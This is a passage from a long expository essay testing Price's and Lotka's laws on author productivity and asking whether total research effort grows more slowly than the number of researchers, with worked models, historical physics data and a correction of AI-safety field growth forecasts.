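Many newer papers use a shortcut based on Price's work. They count anyone with at least 0.749 × √M papers as a core author, where M is the number of papers by the most prolific author, and then check whether the core wrote half of the papers. If the most prolific author wrote 16 papers, the threshold is three. *Global trends and thematic evolution in online consultation with digital health technologies*, which covers work up to 2025, finds 309 core authors among 14,660, more than the √N of 121, and they had a part in 24 percent of the papers. In *Dispersion and Disparity*, on climate communication, a core of 16 people wrote 5.7 percent of the papers.

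The one apparent confirmation I found probably results from inconsistent counting. *Psychosocial and psychological interventions for schizophrenia relapse prevention* credits 58 of 2,930 authors, close to the √N of 54, with 556 papers, or 78 percent of the total of about 710. The 556 looks like the sum of the 58 authors' individual totals, which counts a paper by five of them five times, while the 710 counts every paper once. If so, the fair comparison is with the sum of all 2,930 individual totals, which is at least 3,700, and the 58 authors' share is 15 percent or less.

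Claims about Lotka's exponent need the same care. *MASLD and sarcopenia research (2012–2025)*, a survey of the literature on liver disease and muscle loss, reports a close fit to α = 2, but also that more than 85 percent of authors had only one paper. With α = 2, that share would be 61 percent, and a share of 85 percent would require an exponent of about 3.1.

### Papers on artificial intelligence

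Ahmad, Batcha and Jahina (2019) tested Lotka's law on AI research in *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications*. They searched Web of Science for "artificial intelligence" and found 9,734 papers from 2008 to 2017 by 23,460 different authors, 81 percent of whom had one paper.

The paper reports a fitted exponent of 2.84, and the fitted curve is never more than 0.7 percentage points from the cumulative data. With an exponent of 2, as in the inverse-square law, the gap reaches 20 points. The paper still concludes that AI follows the inverse-square law as well, which its own numbers clearly rule out.

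Their table of authors by number of papers also allows a direct test of Price's law. √N is 153, and the top 153 authors had about 5 percent of the author credits. The 4,465 people with two or more papers together had about 40 percent. Reaching half requires adding 3,100 to 3,200 people with a single paper. The total is then about 7,600 people, which is about a third of all authors and 50 times √N.

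These numbers almost certainly understate how concentrated AI research is. A search for the phrase "artificial intelligence" finds a hospital doctor's only paper on AI in radiology, but misses a paper on neural networks that never uses the phrase. A prolific machine-learning researcher could easily appear in the sample with only one of their fifty papers. The sample also covers only a small part of the field, with fewer than ten thousand papers over ten years.

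Ahmad and colleagues cite a 1979 computer science study that found an exponent of 3, and a reply from the same year arguing that the inverse-square law, with an exponent of 2, fits if the collection of journals is large enough. A better sample of AI papers might therefore have an exponent well below 2.84. The closest guide to the share of authors who would then produce half of the output is computer science as a whole, where it is very roughly 14 percent in Ruiz-Castillo and Costas's data. Those data leave out conference papers, where much of the best AI research appears, so the figure for AI could be quite different. For Price's law to hold in a field of 23,460 authors, the share would have to be 0.65 percent.

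## Does concentration at the top mean that total effort grows slowly?

Concentration at the top does not mean that total effort grows slowly. Price's law describes the size of the group that produces half of a field's output. When the number of researchers grows a hundredfold, the law can hold before and after whether total effort doubles or grows two-hundredfold. How fast the total grows depends mostly on how good the newcomers are, which you can't learn from a list of authors ranked by output at a single date.

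### Half of how much?

By definition, the half-output group produces half of the total, so the total is twice what the group produces. If the group has E members and the average member produces q, then

Q = 2 × E × q.

(Output here is weighted by quality, so a field's total output equals its quality-weighted effort.) This is true of every field, whether or not it obeys Price's law. Premise 2 of the argument about AI replaces E with √N, which Price's law allows, but then treats q as constant, which the law does not justify.

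Suppose a field of 100 people produces 200 units of work a year. Under Price's law, the top ten people produce 100 units, or ten each. The field then grows to 10,000 people and the law still holds, so the half-output group now has 100 members. Here are four ways this could happen:

| What changes | E | q | Q | Growth in Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Starting point) | 10 | 10 | 200 | |
| Every newcomer is weaker than the original hundred | 100 | 2 | 400 | 2-fold |
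| The average core member is as good as before | 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 10-fold |
| The average person is as good as before | 100 | 100 | 20,000 | 100-fold |
| Total output follows N ln N | 100 | 200 | 40,000 | 200-fold |

In the first case, the original hundred people now produce half of the total output. They still produce 200 units, so the total is 400.

The argument about AI depends on the second case. If the original people work as before, the new core consists of its ten original members and ninety newcomers who are just as good. Those ninety are less than 1 percent of the newcomers, whereas the original core was 10 percent of the original field. So the newcomers are much weaker on average, though some are excellent. This could happen, and Price's growth claim describes it, but it is an extra assumption about who joins.

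The last case comes from the standard derivation of Price's law, in which total output grows slightly faster than head count. The derivation includes an impossibly productive top author, so it is poor evidence about how real fields grow. But anyone who uses it to justify the square root can't also use it to argue that output grows slowly.

Price's law determines how much more the average core member produces than the average outsider. That gap can widen because core members become more productive or because outsiders become less so, and these have opposite implications for total effort.

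The ten merged fields show the same problem. Their outputs add up to ten times that of one field, but Premise 2 implies only √10, or about 3.2, times as much. *Price's law is not intensive* also gives the example of a chain of ten supermarkets. If a smaller core meant lower efficiency, the chain would be less efficient than ten independent supermarkets, which would in turn be less efficient than many small shops. Yet competition often leads companies to merge.

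### Taking the best people first

In one simple model, effort does grow as the square root of head count. The model assumes that people enter the field in a set order from a fixed pool of potential researchers, and that each person's contribution stays the same as the field grows.

1. The pool has M people, and the weakest can contribute one unit a year. The number who can contribute at least x units is M/x^a, where a is the tail index, now applied to ability instead of papers.
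2. The r-th ablest person in the pool can therefore contribute (M/r)^(1/a) units.
3. The field takes the best N people. Adding up their contributions, with rank treated as continuous and a above 1, gives

Q = a/(a − 1) × M^(1/a) × N^(1 − 1/a).

If a = 2, this is 2√(MN), so with M fixed, Q grows exactly as the square root of N. In a pool of a million people, the best 100 contribute 20,000 units and the best 10,000 contribute 200,000. The average contribution falls from 200 units to 20, and the last person to join contributes 10 units instead of 100.

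Price's law fails in this model. The best r members of a field of N produce a fraction (r/N)^(1 − 1/a) of its output. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the same formula for the share of wealth that the richest people hold. For a = 2, the fraction is the square root of r/N, so half of the output comes from a quarter of the people in a field of any size. The size doesn't matter because a power law has the same shape above any cutoff. Lowering the bar for entry increases everyone's lead over the weakest member, but it doesn't change how the members above any given rank share their part of the total.

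The half-output group grows a hundredfold, from 25 people to 2,500, while Q grows tenfold. By the identity, q therefore falls to a tenth, from 400 units to 40.

Price's law can hold under ordered entry only if a is 1, the boundary case to which the formula above does not apply. The r-th most able person then contributes M/r units, and the N most able contribute about M ln N, which is the logarithmic form that Egghe and Rousseau proved Price's law requires. Q then grows much more slowly than the square root of N. Squaring the head count only doubles Q, as in the first case of the table above, so a field that has grown from 100 to 10,000 people would need 100 million to double its effort again.

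Either square root can therefore hold without the other. With a fixed pool and ordered entry, they cannot hold together at all.

### Newcomers as good as the people already there

Under random entry, each newcomer is a random draw from the same distribution of ability. If a is above 1, the average ability is a/(a − 1) units, so on average

Q = N × a/(a − 1),

and doubling the head count doubles the effort. The half-output group is again a fixed fraction of the field, and it is the same fraction as under ordered entry.

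| Tail index a | Half-output group | Growth in Q, ordered entry | Growth in Q, random entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | √N | 2-fold | 200-fold |
| 1.5 | 13% of the field | 4.6-fold | 100-fold |
| 2 | 25% | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 3 | 35% | 22-fold | 100-fold |

The table shows growth from 100 people to 10,000. The ordered-entry figures assume a fixed pool, and the random-entry figure for a = 1 still assumes that the top person produces N times as much as the weakest. Each row has one figure for concentration and two very different figures for growth. In Ruiz-Castillo and Costas's data, the half-output group averages 14.5 percent of authors, which corresponds to a tail index of about 1.56. At that index, if papers measured ability, a hundredfold increase in people would mean about five times as much effort under ordered entry and a hundred times as much under random entry.

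The best person in a randomly recruited field also gets better as the field grows. According to *Power-laws in economy and finance*, when fortunes follow a power law, the ratio of the largest fortune to the typical one grows as N^(1/a), where N is the number of people. If ability follows the same pattern with a = 2, a hundredfold increase in people makes the best of them about ten times as able. Under ordered entry, the best person joins first, so growth does not raise the highest ability in the field.

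Growth is slow under ordered entry because the field starts with the best people, but this order gives the highest possible Q for any given head count. In the pool of a million with a = 2, a random 100 people contribute about 200 units, compared with 20,000 for the best 100. Growing the random field to 10,000 people raises its total a hundredfold, to 20,000 units, but the best 10,000 contribute ten times as much.

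For the same reason, Q does not start growing quickly when a field stops selecting for talent. If the founders are the best 100 people and the next 9,900 are drawn at random from the rest of the pool, Q rises from 20,000 to only about 39,600. With random entry, Q grows in proportion to headcount only if the founders were also chosen at random.

### When only some people join because they are good

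Real entry is presumably a mixture, since people also choose a career because they like it, have a friend in it or live near the right university. Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues (2019) built a mixture of this kind into a model of how Americans choose occupations, in which a fraction δ of the population chooses by taste and the rest choose by talent. In one of their examples, if discrimination kept most women out of law in 1960, those who became lawyers anyway were unusually talented, and less talented women joined them when the barriers fell.

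In the model, the geometric average of worker quality contains a factor of p^(−(1 − δ)/a), where p is the share of the group that works in the occupation. I write a for a combination of two of the model's parameters, one for how much talent varies and one for how strongly spending on education raises skill. At δ = 0, everyone sorts by talent and the dilution is the same as under ordered entry, while at δ = 1 there is no dilution. With a = 2, a hundredfold increase in p reduces this factor to about a third of its original value at δ = ½, compared with a tenth at δ = 0.

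Q, however, depends on the ordinary average, so mixed entry can leave its growth close to that under fully ordered entry. Suppose that at every size half of the field's members are the ablest people in the pool of a million, again with a = 2, and the other half are a random draw. Going from 100 people to 10,000 then multiplies Q by about 10.6, hardly more than under fully ordered entry. Even if nine tenths of the members are a random draw, Q grows only about 12.5-fold. The few who joined by ability produce most of the total, so its growth mostly reflects the growth in their output.

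Growth also stays slow if recruiters make mistakes in judging ability. Suppose they choose the people who look most able, but misjudge each person by a random factor, typically up to about 2.7 in either direction (a lognormal error). With a = 2 and a field much smaller than the pool, this lowers Q by about 40 percent at every size, so Q still grows roughly as the square root of N. Moderate selection is therefore enough for slow growth in this model, provided that the pool is fixed and its very best people tend to join early.

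### A pool that grows with the field

The second condition is more likely to fail. In the formula for ordered entry, doubling both M and N doubles Q, for any value of a. If the pool grows as fast as the field, the field always takes the same fraction of it, so the average newcomer is as good as the average founder was.

If the pool grows more slowly than the field, the growth rate of total effort, Q, is a weighted average of the two rates, with weight 1/a on the pool and 1 − 1/a on the field. For a = 2 the weights are equal, so if the field grows at 20 percent a year and the pool at 10 percent, effort grows at 15 percent (with continuously compounded rates). The claim that effort grows at half the rate of head count holds in the special case where a = 2 and the pool does not grow.

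The talent pool is hard to define. It could be everyone with a computer science degree or everyone in the world who could learn the work, and it can grow quickly when students hear about a field or physicists switch to it.

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, applied similar reasoning to the whole American economy. In their model, workers decide whether to go to college and then whether to do research, and the average ability of researchers falls as long as research's share of the labour force is growing. Once that share levels off, average ability stops falling and effort grows as fast as the population. In an appendix to the paper, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) showed that the economy's long-run growth rate is the same with or without self-selection. They therefore call the effect transitional, though the transition can last for decades.

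They also pointed out that ordered entry implicitly assumes that the people with the most to gain from research tend to be the ablest researchers. People go into research if it suits them better than the alternatives, so someone who would make a superb researcher but an even better trader might join only when research pay rises. Newcomers are weaker than incumbents only if the assumption holds. If the ablest researchers tended to have the least to gain, expansion would raise average ability.

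All of this concerns effort, an input to research. In their appendix, Ekerdt and Wu also raise effort to a power λ to get the flow of new ideas. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort yields less than twice as many ideas, even when the newcomers are excellent. So if a field's progress has not kept up with its head count, weak newcomers are not necessarily the cause.

### A mistake about AI safety researchers

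A forecast about AI safety, the field that tries to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, briefly included the argument that Price's law implies slow growth. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) put the number of full-time technical researchers at about 300 and modelled it as growing by 28 percent a year. The first version of the post also used Price's law to predict their output, concluding that "productivity increases linearly as the number of contributors increases exponentially".

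A reader of the post, David M. Perlman, pointed out that the square root of an exponential is still an exponential, with half the growth rate. McAleese agreed.

The error from assuming linear growth depends on how far ahead you look. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese counted about 600 technical staff and fitted a growth rate of 21 percent a year. The square root of 1.21 is 1.1, so on the square-root assumption output would grow by 10 percent a year. After ten years it would be 2.6 times as large, compared with 2 times under linear growth with the same first-year increase. After thirty years it would be 17 times as large, compared with 4 times under linear growth. The head count would by then be about 300 times as large, which is one reason not to extrapolate that far.

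The psychologist Jordan Peterson makes much the same mistake about companies in *The Weird Thing About Price's Law*, where he says that as a company grows, "incompetence grows exponentially, and competence grows linearly". In his own example, a company of 100 employees has a productive core of ten, and a company of 10,000 has a core of 100. If the core grew linearly, the larger company would have a core of 1,000.

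Exponential growth in people gives linear growth in output if output follows the logarithm of head count, as Price suggested in 1965 for the stature of a field's literature. Output also follows the logarithm if Price's law holds at every size, the pool is fixed and the ablest people join first. So McAleese's original conclusion could have been right under those assumptions, but it did not follow from the square root.

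Perlman corrected the algebra but not the step from a share to a total. McAleese fixed that step too, by replacing the whole passage. On another reader's advice, McAleese used Lotka's law, with an exponent of 2.3 fitted to six months of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. McAleese found that doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of posts, because the numbers of prolific and unprolific researchers grow in the same proportion.

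McAleese's calculation assumes random entry. It doubles the number of people at every level of output, so total output doubles by assumption. The same exponent implies a tail index of 1.3, and under ordered entry from a fixed pool, doubling the field would then raise its output by only 17 percent. The forum data cannot show which is closer to the truth, because they cover one period and the question is about change. McAleese added that more posts need not mean faster progress, which also depends on whether people can divide up the large problems.

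McAleese still used Price's law in an August 2023 comment, writing that if 400 people work on AI safety, 20 of them may be making half of the contributions. The Lotka exponent of 2.3 gives about the same number, since it implies that 5 percent of authors produce half of the output when individual output has no ceiling. At 40,000 people, however, Price's law would give 200 and the exponent about 2,000.

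### What counts as an elite

How fast the number of good researchers grows between two dates depends on what "good" means, and at least four definitions are in use.

An elite can be the smallest group that produces some share of the output, like the half-output group. It can be a percentile, such as the top 1 percent. It can be everybody who meets an absolute standard, or everybody who has received some scarce form of recognition, such as a prize or a seat in an academy. This is how each of them grows in the pool of a million people with a = 2, when the field goes from 100 people to 10,000:

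| Measure | Ordered entry | Random entry |
|---|---|---|
| Half-output group | 25 → 2,500 | 25 → 2,500 |
| Top 1 percent | 1 → 100 | 1 → 100 |
| People who contribute at least 20 units | 100 → 2,500 | 0.25 → 25 |
| Winners of ten yearly prizes | 10 → 10 | 10 → 10 |
| Q | 20,000 → 200,000 | 200 → 20,000 |

The number of people in the top 1 percent grows in proportion to head count, whatever happens to quality. Under ordered entry, the least able member of the top 1 percent is a tenth as able in the larger field as in the smaller one.

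The number of prizewinners does not measure growth in talent, because the committee decides how many prizes to award. Under random entry, the tenth-best person in the larger field is about ten times as able as the tenth-best person was before, but there are still ten prizes. Dividing the number of winners by the number of researchers would therefore give a steep decline, even though the average researcher was as good as before. If the committee then awarded twenty prizes, the number of winners would double without any change in the researchers.

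Only the absolute standard can distinguish random entry from ordered entry, and it is the natural reading of Price's growth claim, but the result depends on where you set the bar. Under random entry, the number of people above any fixed bar grows in proportion to head count. Under ordered entry, it grows only until everyone in the pool who can clear the bar has joined. Under ordered entry in this example, the number of good researchers grows a hundredfold if the bar is 10 units, tenfold if it is about 32 units, as Price claimed, and not at all if it is 100 units.

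## Has the number of good scientists grown more slowly than the number of scientists?

The answer depends on how strictly you define "good." American universities hired many more physicists in the early 1960s and then cut back sharply. The number whose work attracted at least some notice rose and fell roughly in line with hiring, which contradicts Price's growth claim. But the numbers of famous scientists and celebrated discoveries seem to have increased much more slowly than science as a whole. Since people can pay attention to only so many scientists and discoveries, those numbers could grow slowly even if talent were as common as ever.

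### Physicists hired in good times and bad

*Little science, big science revisited* (Cole and Meyer, 1985) is the most direct test of Price's growth claim. Cole and Meyer counted the new assistant professors in American PhD-granting physics departments each year from 1963 to 1975. They then calculated the share of each year's cohort whose published work was cited at least once in the first three years after appointment.

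If departments had hired the ablest people first from a fixed pool, this share should have fallen as hiring grew and recovered as hiring shrank. If entry had been random, it should have stayed the same. It stayed roughly the same, and Cole and Meyer concluded that the number of scientists able to contribute through published research is "a linear function" of the number who enter.

Because hiring rose and then fell, this is a better test than comparing two dates in a growing field. Citations tend to become more plentiful over time, which could hide a decline in quality while hiring grows. When hiring shrinks, the same trend would add to any improvement in quality, so the share should climb steeply. According to the blog Nintil, Cole and Meyer also limited their analysis to *Physical Review* and *Physical Review Letters*, because new journals founded in those years would have increased citations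 by themselves.

For a rough calculation, suppose that 40 percent of a cohort receive a citation in time, that ability has a tail index of 2, and that citations arrive at random at a rate proportional to ability. If departments hire twice as many people from the same pool, the share cited in time drops to about 31 percent. The figures on Nintil imply about 280 new assistant professors a year between 1963 and 1965, so chance would typically move a single year's share by about three percentage points. A nine-point drop should therefore show up over several cohorts, but a drop of two or three points could easily be mistaken for no change.

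The result does not prove that entry was random. Universities were also training many more physicists in the 1960s, and if the pool grows as fast as the field, ordered entry also gives a constant share. The years of decline are harder to explain this way. Departments with few posts and many applicants could presumably be choosy, yet the people they hired were no more likely to receive citations. Perhaps departments couldn't tell in advance who would do good work, or perhaps some of the best students saw the job market and left physics.

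### One citation in three years

Many of these physicists did not meet even the low standard of one citation in three years. Of those hired between 1963 and 1965, 376 (45 percent) received no citations in eleven years. Only 212 (25 percent) had five or more citations to the work they published in any one of the four periods that Cole and Meyer examined.

Compare this with the physicists who won a Nobel Prize between 1955 and 1965. They averaged 58 citations each in the 1961 citation index alone, while other scientists in the index averaged 5.5. About 1 percent of the quarter of a million scientists in that index had 58 or more. (The index covers far more than two journals, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the gap is enormous.)

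Even this low bar rules out the simplest kind of ordered entry, in which departments rank candidates correctly and hire from the top. Under that system, once some recruits failed to clear the bar, any additional recruits would have failed too. The number of physicists with citations would then have stopped growing, but it grew with hiring.

But the test can't show what happened to the number of exceptional physicists. About 840 people were new assistant professors in those first three years, so the top 1 percent is only eight people, and a drop to six could easily be chance. Since growth under ordered entry depends on how good a physicist must be to count, Price's growth claim could be false for competent physicists and still be true for outstanding ones.

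A small part of a field may contribute a large part of its quality-weighted effort, Q. If the number of competent people doubles and the number of outstanding people does not, Q less than doubles. Cole and Meyer's result supports proportional growth in Q only if the number of people at higher levels of ability grew at the same rate as the number at lower levels.

Their sample also includes only physicists who already had a post in a research department. It leaves out physicists in industry and at teaching colleges, so an expansion could have changed the average quality of all physicists without changing the quality of this group.

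### Could science shrink without loss?

The fall in hiring also bore on one of Stephen Cole's own earlier conclusions. In 1972, he and Jonathan Cole argued in *The Ortega Hypothesis* that a fairly small number of physicists produce the work on which later discoveries build. The title refers to the opposing view, held by the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, that science advances largely through the work of mediocre people.

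One study examined the citations in the most cited paper of each of 84 physicists. According to Nintil's summary, 60 percent of the citations went to people at nine leading departments, which employed 21 percent of physicists. People with at least one award received 70 percent of the citations and made up 26 percent of physicists. Minor papers also relied disproportionately on the work of eminent scientists.

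The Coles then asked whether physics could advance just as fast with far fewer people. Even in important papers, 15 to 20 percent of citations went to work from outside the elite, but the Coles thought that most of these lesser contributors were replaceable because somebody else would have done the same work. They also thought that physicists outside the elite were not essential as teachers, since 80 percent of American Nobel laureates had received their doctorates from only nine universities.

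The journalist Bernard Dixon stated the conclusion more bluntly than the Coles had. In *Shoddy research* (*The Spectator*, 1972), he wrote that they had "demolished" the idea that everyone contributes, and asked why one should not curb the number of unproductive scientists.

But cutting only the unproductive scientists requires knowing in advance who they will be. The Coles believed that departments could recognize promising applicants. They worried more about self-selection, because a shrinking field might lose some very bright people to other careers. Their argument for having fewer physicists therefore depended on something close to ordered entry, in which the weakest scientists are the last to join and would be the first to go.

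Cole and Meyer's data gave little support to this assumption. When departments hired fewer physicists, the number of promising young physicists also fell, which Cole and Meyer attributed to the tighter job market. In the passage that Nintil quotes, they rejected both Price's claim about good scientists and the 1972 paper's suggestion that the number of scientists could fall without slowing scientific progress. Stephen Cole was withdrawing a well-known conclusion of his own, although the evidence against it came from only one discipline in one country.

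His reversal left the 1972 citation patterns intact, and later work has mostly confirmed them. In a much larger test, *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* (Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff, 2010) examined about 870,000 papers from 2003 and nearly ten million of their references. In all four broad fields studied, highly cited papers relied more on earlier highly cited papers than other papers did. The difference was large in the life and health sciences and much smaller in the physical and social sciences.

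Authors might cite whatever is already famous. Bornmann and colleagues checked this by repeating the analysis using only references to papers from 2002, which were too new to have a reputation, and found nearly the same pattern. MacRoberts and MacRoberts raised a different objection in 1986. If a paper builds on ten others, and later authors cite only that paper, their citations don't show that their work also depends on the ten.

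This evidence doesn't settle whether the elite could manage without everybody else. Bornmann and colleagues acknowledged that top papers also cite a good deal of middling work, and that nobody knows whether the top papers would have been possible without it. Like Price's law, these citation patterns describe concentration at one date, so we can learn little about growth from them.

### Higher standards and slower growth

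Nicholas Rescher came closer to Price's view with his theory that knowledge grows only as the logarithm of information. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means that the knowledge added by each new piece of information is inversely proportional to the amount of information that already exists. The ten-thousandth paper on a subject would add a tenth as much as the thousandth. If information grows exponentially, knowledge therefore grows only linearly, as in Price's 1965 remark about the stature of a field.

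Rescher also held that growth slows at each higher level of quality, from the routine to the first-rate. He called this quality retardation and summarized it in *Quality Retardation* (2009). We can model this by making the number of papers at each level proportional to a power of the total, with smaller exponents at higher levels. If the total grows a hundredfold, the number of papers grows about 32-fold at a level with an exponent of ¾, tenfold with an exponent of ½ (the square-root rule), and about threefold with an exponent of ¼.

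Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested the theory on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics by comparing the number of people at work with the number of first-rate contributors. The number of contributors at higher levels of quality did grow more slowly. The logarithm fitted better than the square root except in the two disciplines' early phases, when the square root seemed to fit better. Mathematics and physics did not differ in this respect.

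The two formulas give very different results for large fields. In a field of 1,000 people, hiring another 100 would raise the number of first-rate contributors by about 4.9 percent under the square root, but by only 1.4 percent under the logarithm. At 100,000 people, the same 10 percent increase in size would still raise it by 4.9 percent under the square root, but by only 0.8 percent under the logarithm.

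The history does not follow either curve smoothly. Wagner-Döbler found that the returns fluctuated strongly, and took this as a sign that science advances in cycles. A forecaster with only ten or twenty years of data could therefore mistake one phase of a cycle for a law.

Others, including the economists Holub, Tappeiner and Eberharter in *The Iron Law of Important Articles* (1991), had asked the same question about particular literatures. One of the most extreme estimates is in Stuhlhofer's *Unser Wissen verdoppelt sich alle 100 Jahre* ("Our knowledge doubles every 100 years", 1983). He compared textbooks of different ages, counted important discoveries in chronological tables, and counted famous scientists in encyclopedias and histories of science. All three methods gave a doubling time of about a century, instead of the fifteen years that people often quote for knowledge as a whole.

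It is worth working out what these doubling times imply. A quantity that doubles every fifteen years grows about a hundredfold in a century:

| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth in a century |
|---|---|---|
| Science as a whole | 15 years | 102-fold |
| Very good science, according to Price | 20 years | 32-fold |
| Square root of science as a whole | 30 years | 10-fold |
| Famous scientists and discoveries, according to Stuhlhofer | 100 years | 2-fold |

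Price's own figure for very good science is above the square root, and Stuhlhofer's is far below it. A hundredfold increase that produces only a doubling implies an exponent of 0.15 instead of 0.5. The two estimates contradict each other if they measure the same thing. More likely they measure different levels of distinction, and there is no particular reason the square root should apply to the level that matters for research effort.

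The historical results are roughly what we would expect if the most able people in a fixed pool entered science first, since the pool would run out of them first. But scientists are classed as first-rate because they made a first-rate contribution, which takes opportunity as well as ability. If the great problems of a field become scarcer or harder, equally able people will make fewer great discoveries. Rescher's theory is about what research yields, and slow growth in results is weak evidence that scientists became less able.

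### How crowding hides good work

Stuhlhofer's three methods also share a weakness. Textbooks, chronological tables and encyclopedias all have limited space. A 300-page physics textbook that kept pace with the literature, doubling every fifteen years, would have about 30,000 pages after a century, too many for any student to read. So authors leave things out, and the standard for inclusion rises as the field grows.

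The effect is much the same as with a fixed number of prizes. As long as the books grow more slowly than science does, the number of recognized scientists will understate the growth in good ones. The three methods' agreement on a century is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because all three could be measuring how much readers are willing to read.

Citations seem less scarce, since every new paper adds its own references. Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues (2024) found in *The Gerontocratization of Science* that the share of papers without a citation in their first two years has fallen steadily in all the disciplines they studied, even though the number of papers has grown exponentially. If a good paper is one that is cited at least once in that time, the number of good papers has grown faster than the total. This is another reason to be cautious about using a low standard to compare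 distant dates.

A field's top papers compete for the attention of the same readers. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) studied 90 million papers in 241 subjects and found that new work is less likely to gain wide attention when a field publishes more papers a year. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most cited 0.1 percent of papers received 1.5 percent of the field's citations when it published about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7 percent when it published 100,000.

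The most cited papers also stay at the top for longer in larger fields. Chu and Evans compared each field's 50 most cited papers with the next year's 50. The rank correlation between the two lists (1 would mean an identical order) was about 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000. In the largest fields, the most cited papers received about as many citations each year as the year before, on average, while papers just outside the top 1 percent received about 17 percent fewer each year. A new paper in a larger field was therefore less likely ever to reach the top 0.1 percent.

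They also used a measure of disruption. A paper scores high if later authors cite it without also citing the older work it built on, and low if they cite both. Chu and Evans reported the shares of disruptive papers in fields of different sizes, and multiplying these shares by the number of papers gives approximate counts:

| Papers a year | More disruptive than not | In the top 5 percent for disruption |
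|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 490 | 88 |
| 10,000 | 2,700 | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13,000 | 600 |
| Growth | 27-fold | 7-fold |

This looks very much like quality retardation. When the number of papers grows a hundredfold, the count at the lower standard grows 27-fold and the count at the higher one grows sevenfold, not far from the tenfold growth that Price's square-root law predicts. If disruption measured ability, this would suggest that the share of talented scientists falls as a field grows, roughly as Price claimed.

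Chu and Evans have another explanation. People with too many papers to judge each on its merits fall back on the ones everyone knows, and authors tie their own work to those papers to make it easier to place. New ideas may also arrive so fast that none gets enough attention to spread. Either way, a good paper that would succeed in a small field can fail in a large one. This especially affects the disruption score, because it drops when later authors also cite the familiar classics.

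Chu and Evans found that experienced scholars also cite the classics more as their field grows, and that this depends much more on the field's current size than on its size when they entered. An influx of weaker newcomers therefore cannot fully explain the shift.

Slower growth in the number of good scientists could still be part of the explanation. Chu and Evans acknowledge that their analysis does not rule out other causes, although the effect of field size remains when they allow for the passage of time. Crowding may also slow a field's progress, even if its researchers are as able as before, because they avoid unfamiliar ideas or never hear of them. We could not tell from a count of important papers whether a field had slowed because of crowding or because a smaller share of its scientists were good.

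Houssard and colleagues used a simulation to test whether growth alone could produce such a pattern. In their data, the group of papers that receives 80 percent of each year's citations has shrunk, and the average age of its papers has risen by almost five years. Their model combines random discovery of papers, a tendency to cite what others have cited, and exponential growth of the literature. None of these makes later papers worse than earlier ones, but the old papers still become more dominant as the literature expands. This shows that a recognized elite can grow slowly without any decline in talent, though it doesn't rule out a decline in other cases.

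A better test would use a standard that people can meet without displacing someone else. Mathematics offers one, since a proof is valid whether or not anybody has time to read it. Wagner-Döbler found constant or even increasing returns in nineteenth-century mathematics when output was measured in new formulas, theorems and axioms, in contrast to the diminishing returns in first-rate contributors. But counting theorems ignores their quality, giving a minor lemma the same weight as a great result, and Wagner-Döbler called this side of the principle scientific "mass production".

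## How much of the fall in output per researcher comes from weaker entrants?

According to one detailed estimate, the average ability of American researchers has halved since 1960, which would explain roughly two fifths of the fall in progress per researcher. The estimate relies on earnings data and on a doubtful assumption about which college graduates go into research. Duplicated work and harder problems could explain the rest, but their effects on a field's totals look the same as those of weaker entrants.

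### Eighteen times as many researchers

The best-known example of falling output per researcher is Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) treated this as steady growth of 35 percent a year from 1971 to 2014. The number of researchers working on chips rose 18-fold over that period, so by the end each contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in 1971.

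The increase was between 8-fold and 26-fold, depending on which research spending is counted across the industry. For Intel alone it was 347-fold, but Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports falling research productivity in almost every area it covers. The decline was about 5 percent a year for crop yields and similar for cancer and heart disease. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed somewhat.

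These figures measure progress as percentage growth. Chip density rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so each researcher added over 150,000 times as many transistors per chip in 2014 as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

### Three causes in one equation

Economists often describe research with a production function, an equation that relates new ideas to the effort and knowledge that go into them:

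dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^φ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | The stock of ideas, or the level of technology |
| dA/dt | How fast that stock grows |
| L | Effective research labour, which is the same as quality-weighted effort, Q |
| λ | How strongly new ideas respond to more effort |
| φ | How existing ideas affect the search for new ones |
| δ | A constant for the general efficiency of research |

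Weaker entrants make research effort, L, grow more slowly than the head count, N. Duplicated work makes λ, the exponent on L, less than 1. If two laboratories make the same discovery, both add to L, but the stock of ideas grows by only one. With λ = 0.5, four times the effort yields twice as many new ideas.

Harder problems lower φ, which is positive when earlier discoveries help people make new ones and negative when the easy discoveries are running out.

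Even with a positive φ, steady percentage growth can require more and more effort. Dividing the equation by A gives a growth rate of δ × L^λ × A^(φ − 1). If φ is below 1, this rate falls as A rises unless effort grows to compensate. For chips, an 18-fold increase in effort kept growth steady while density rose three-million-fold, which implies a φ of about 0.8 if λ is 1. Earlier work therefore helped chip researchers a lot, but not quite enough to sustain that growth without more people.

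Bloom and colleagues assumed that λ is 1, partly because there is no consensus on its value. They also argued that doubling a field within a year would cause more duplication than doubling it gradually. If λ were 0.5, the 18-fold increase in chip research would count as only a 4.2-fold increase. Research productivity would still have fallen, but by much less.

### Three explanations for the same totals

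Suppose a field grows from 100 researchers to 10,000 and its output rises from 100 ideas a year to 1,000. Output has grown as the square root of head count, and any one of the three causes could explain this by itself: average ability may have fallen to a tenth of what it was, λ may be 0.5 with ability unchanged, or the problems may have become ten times as hard for everyone.

| | Weaker entrants | Duplicated work | Harder problems |
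|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas a year from all 10,000 people | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
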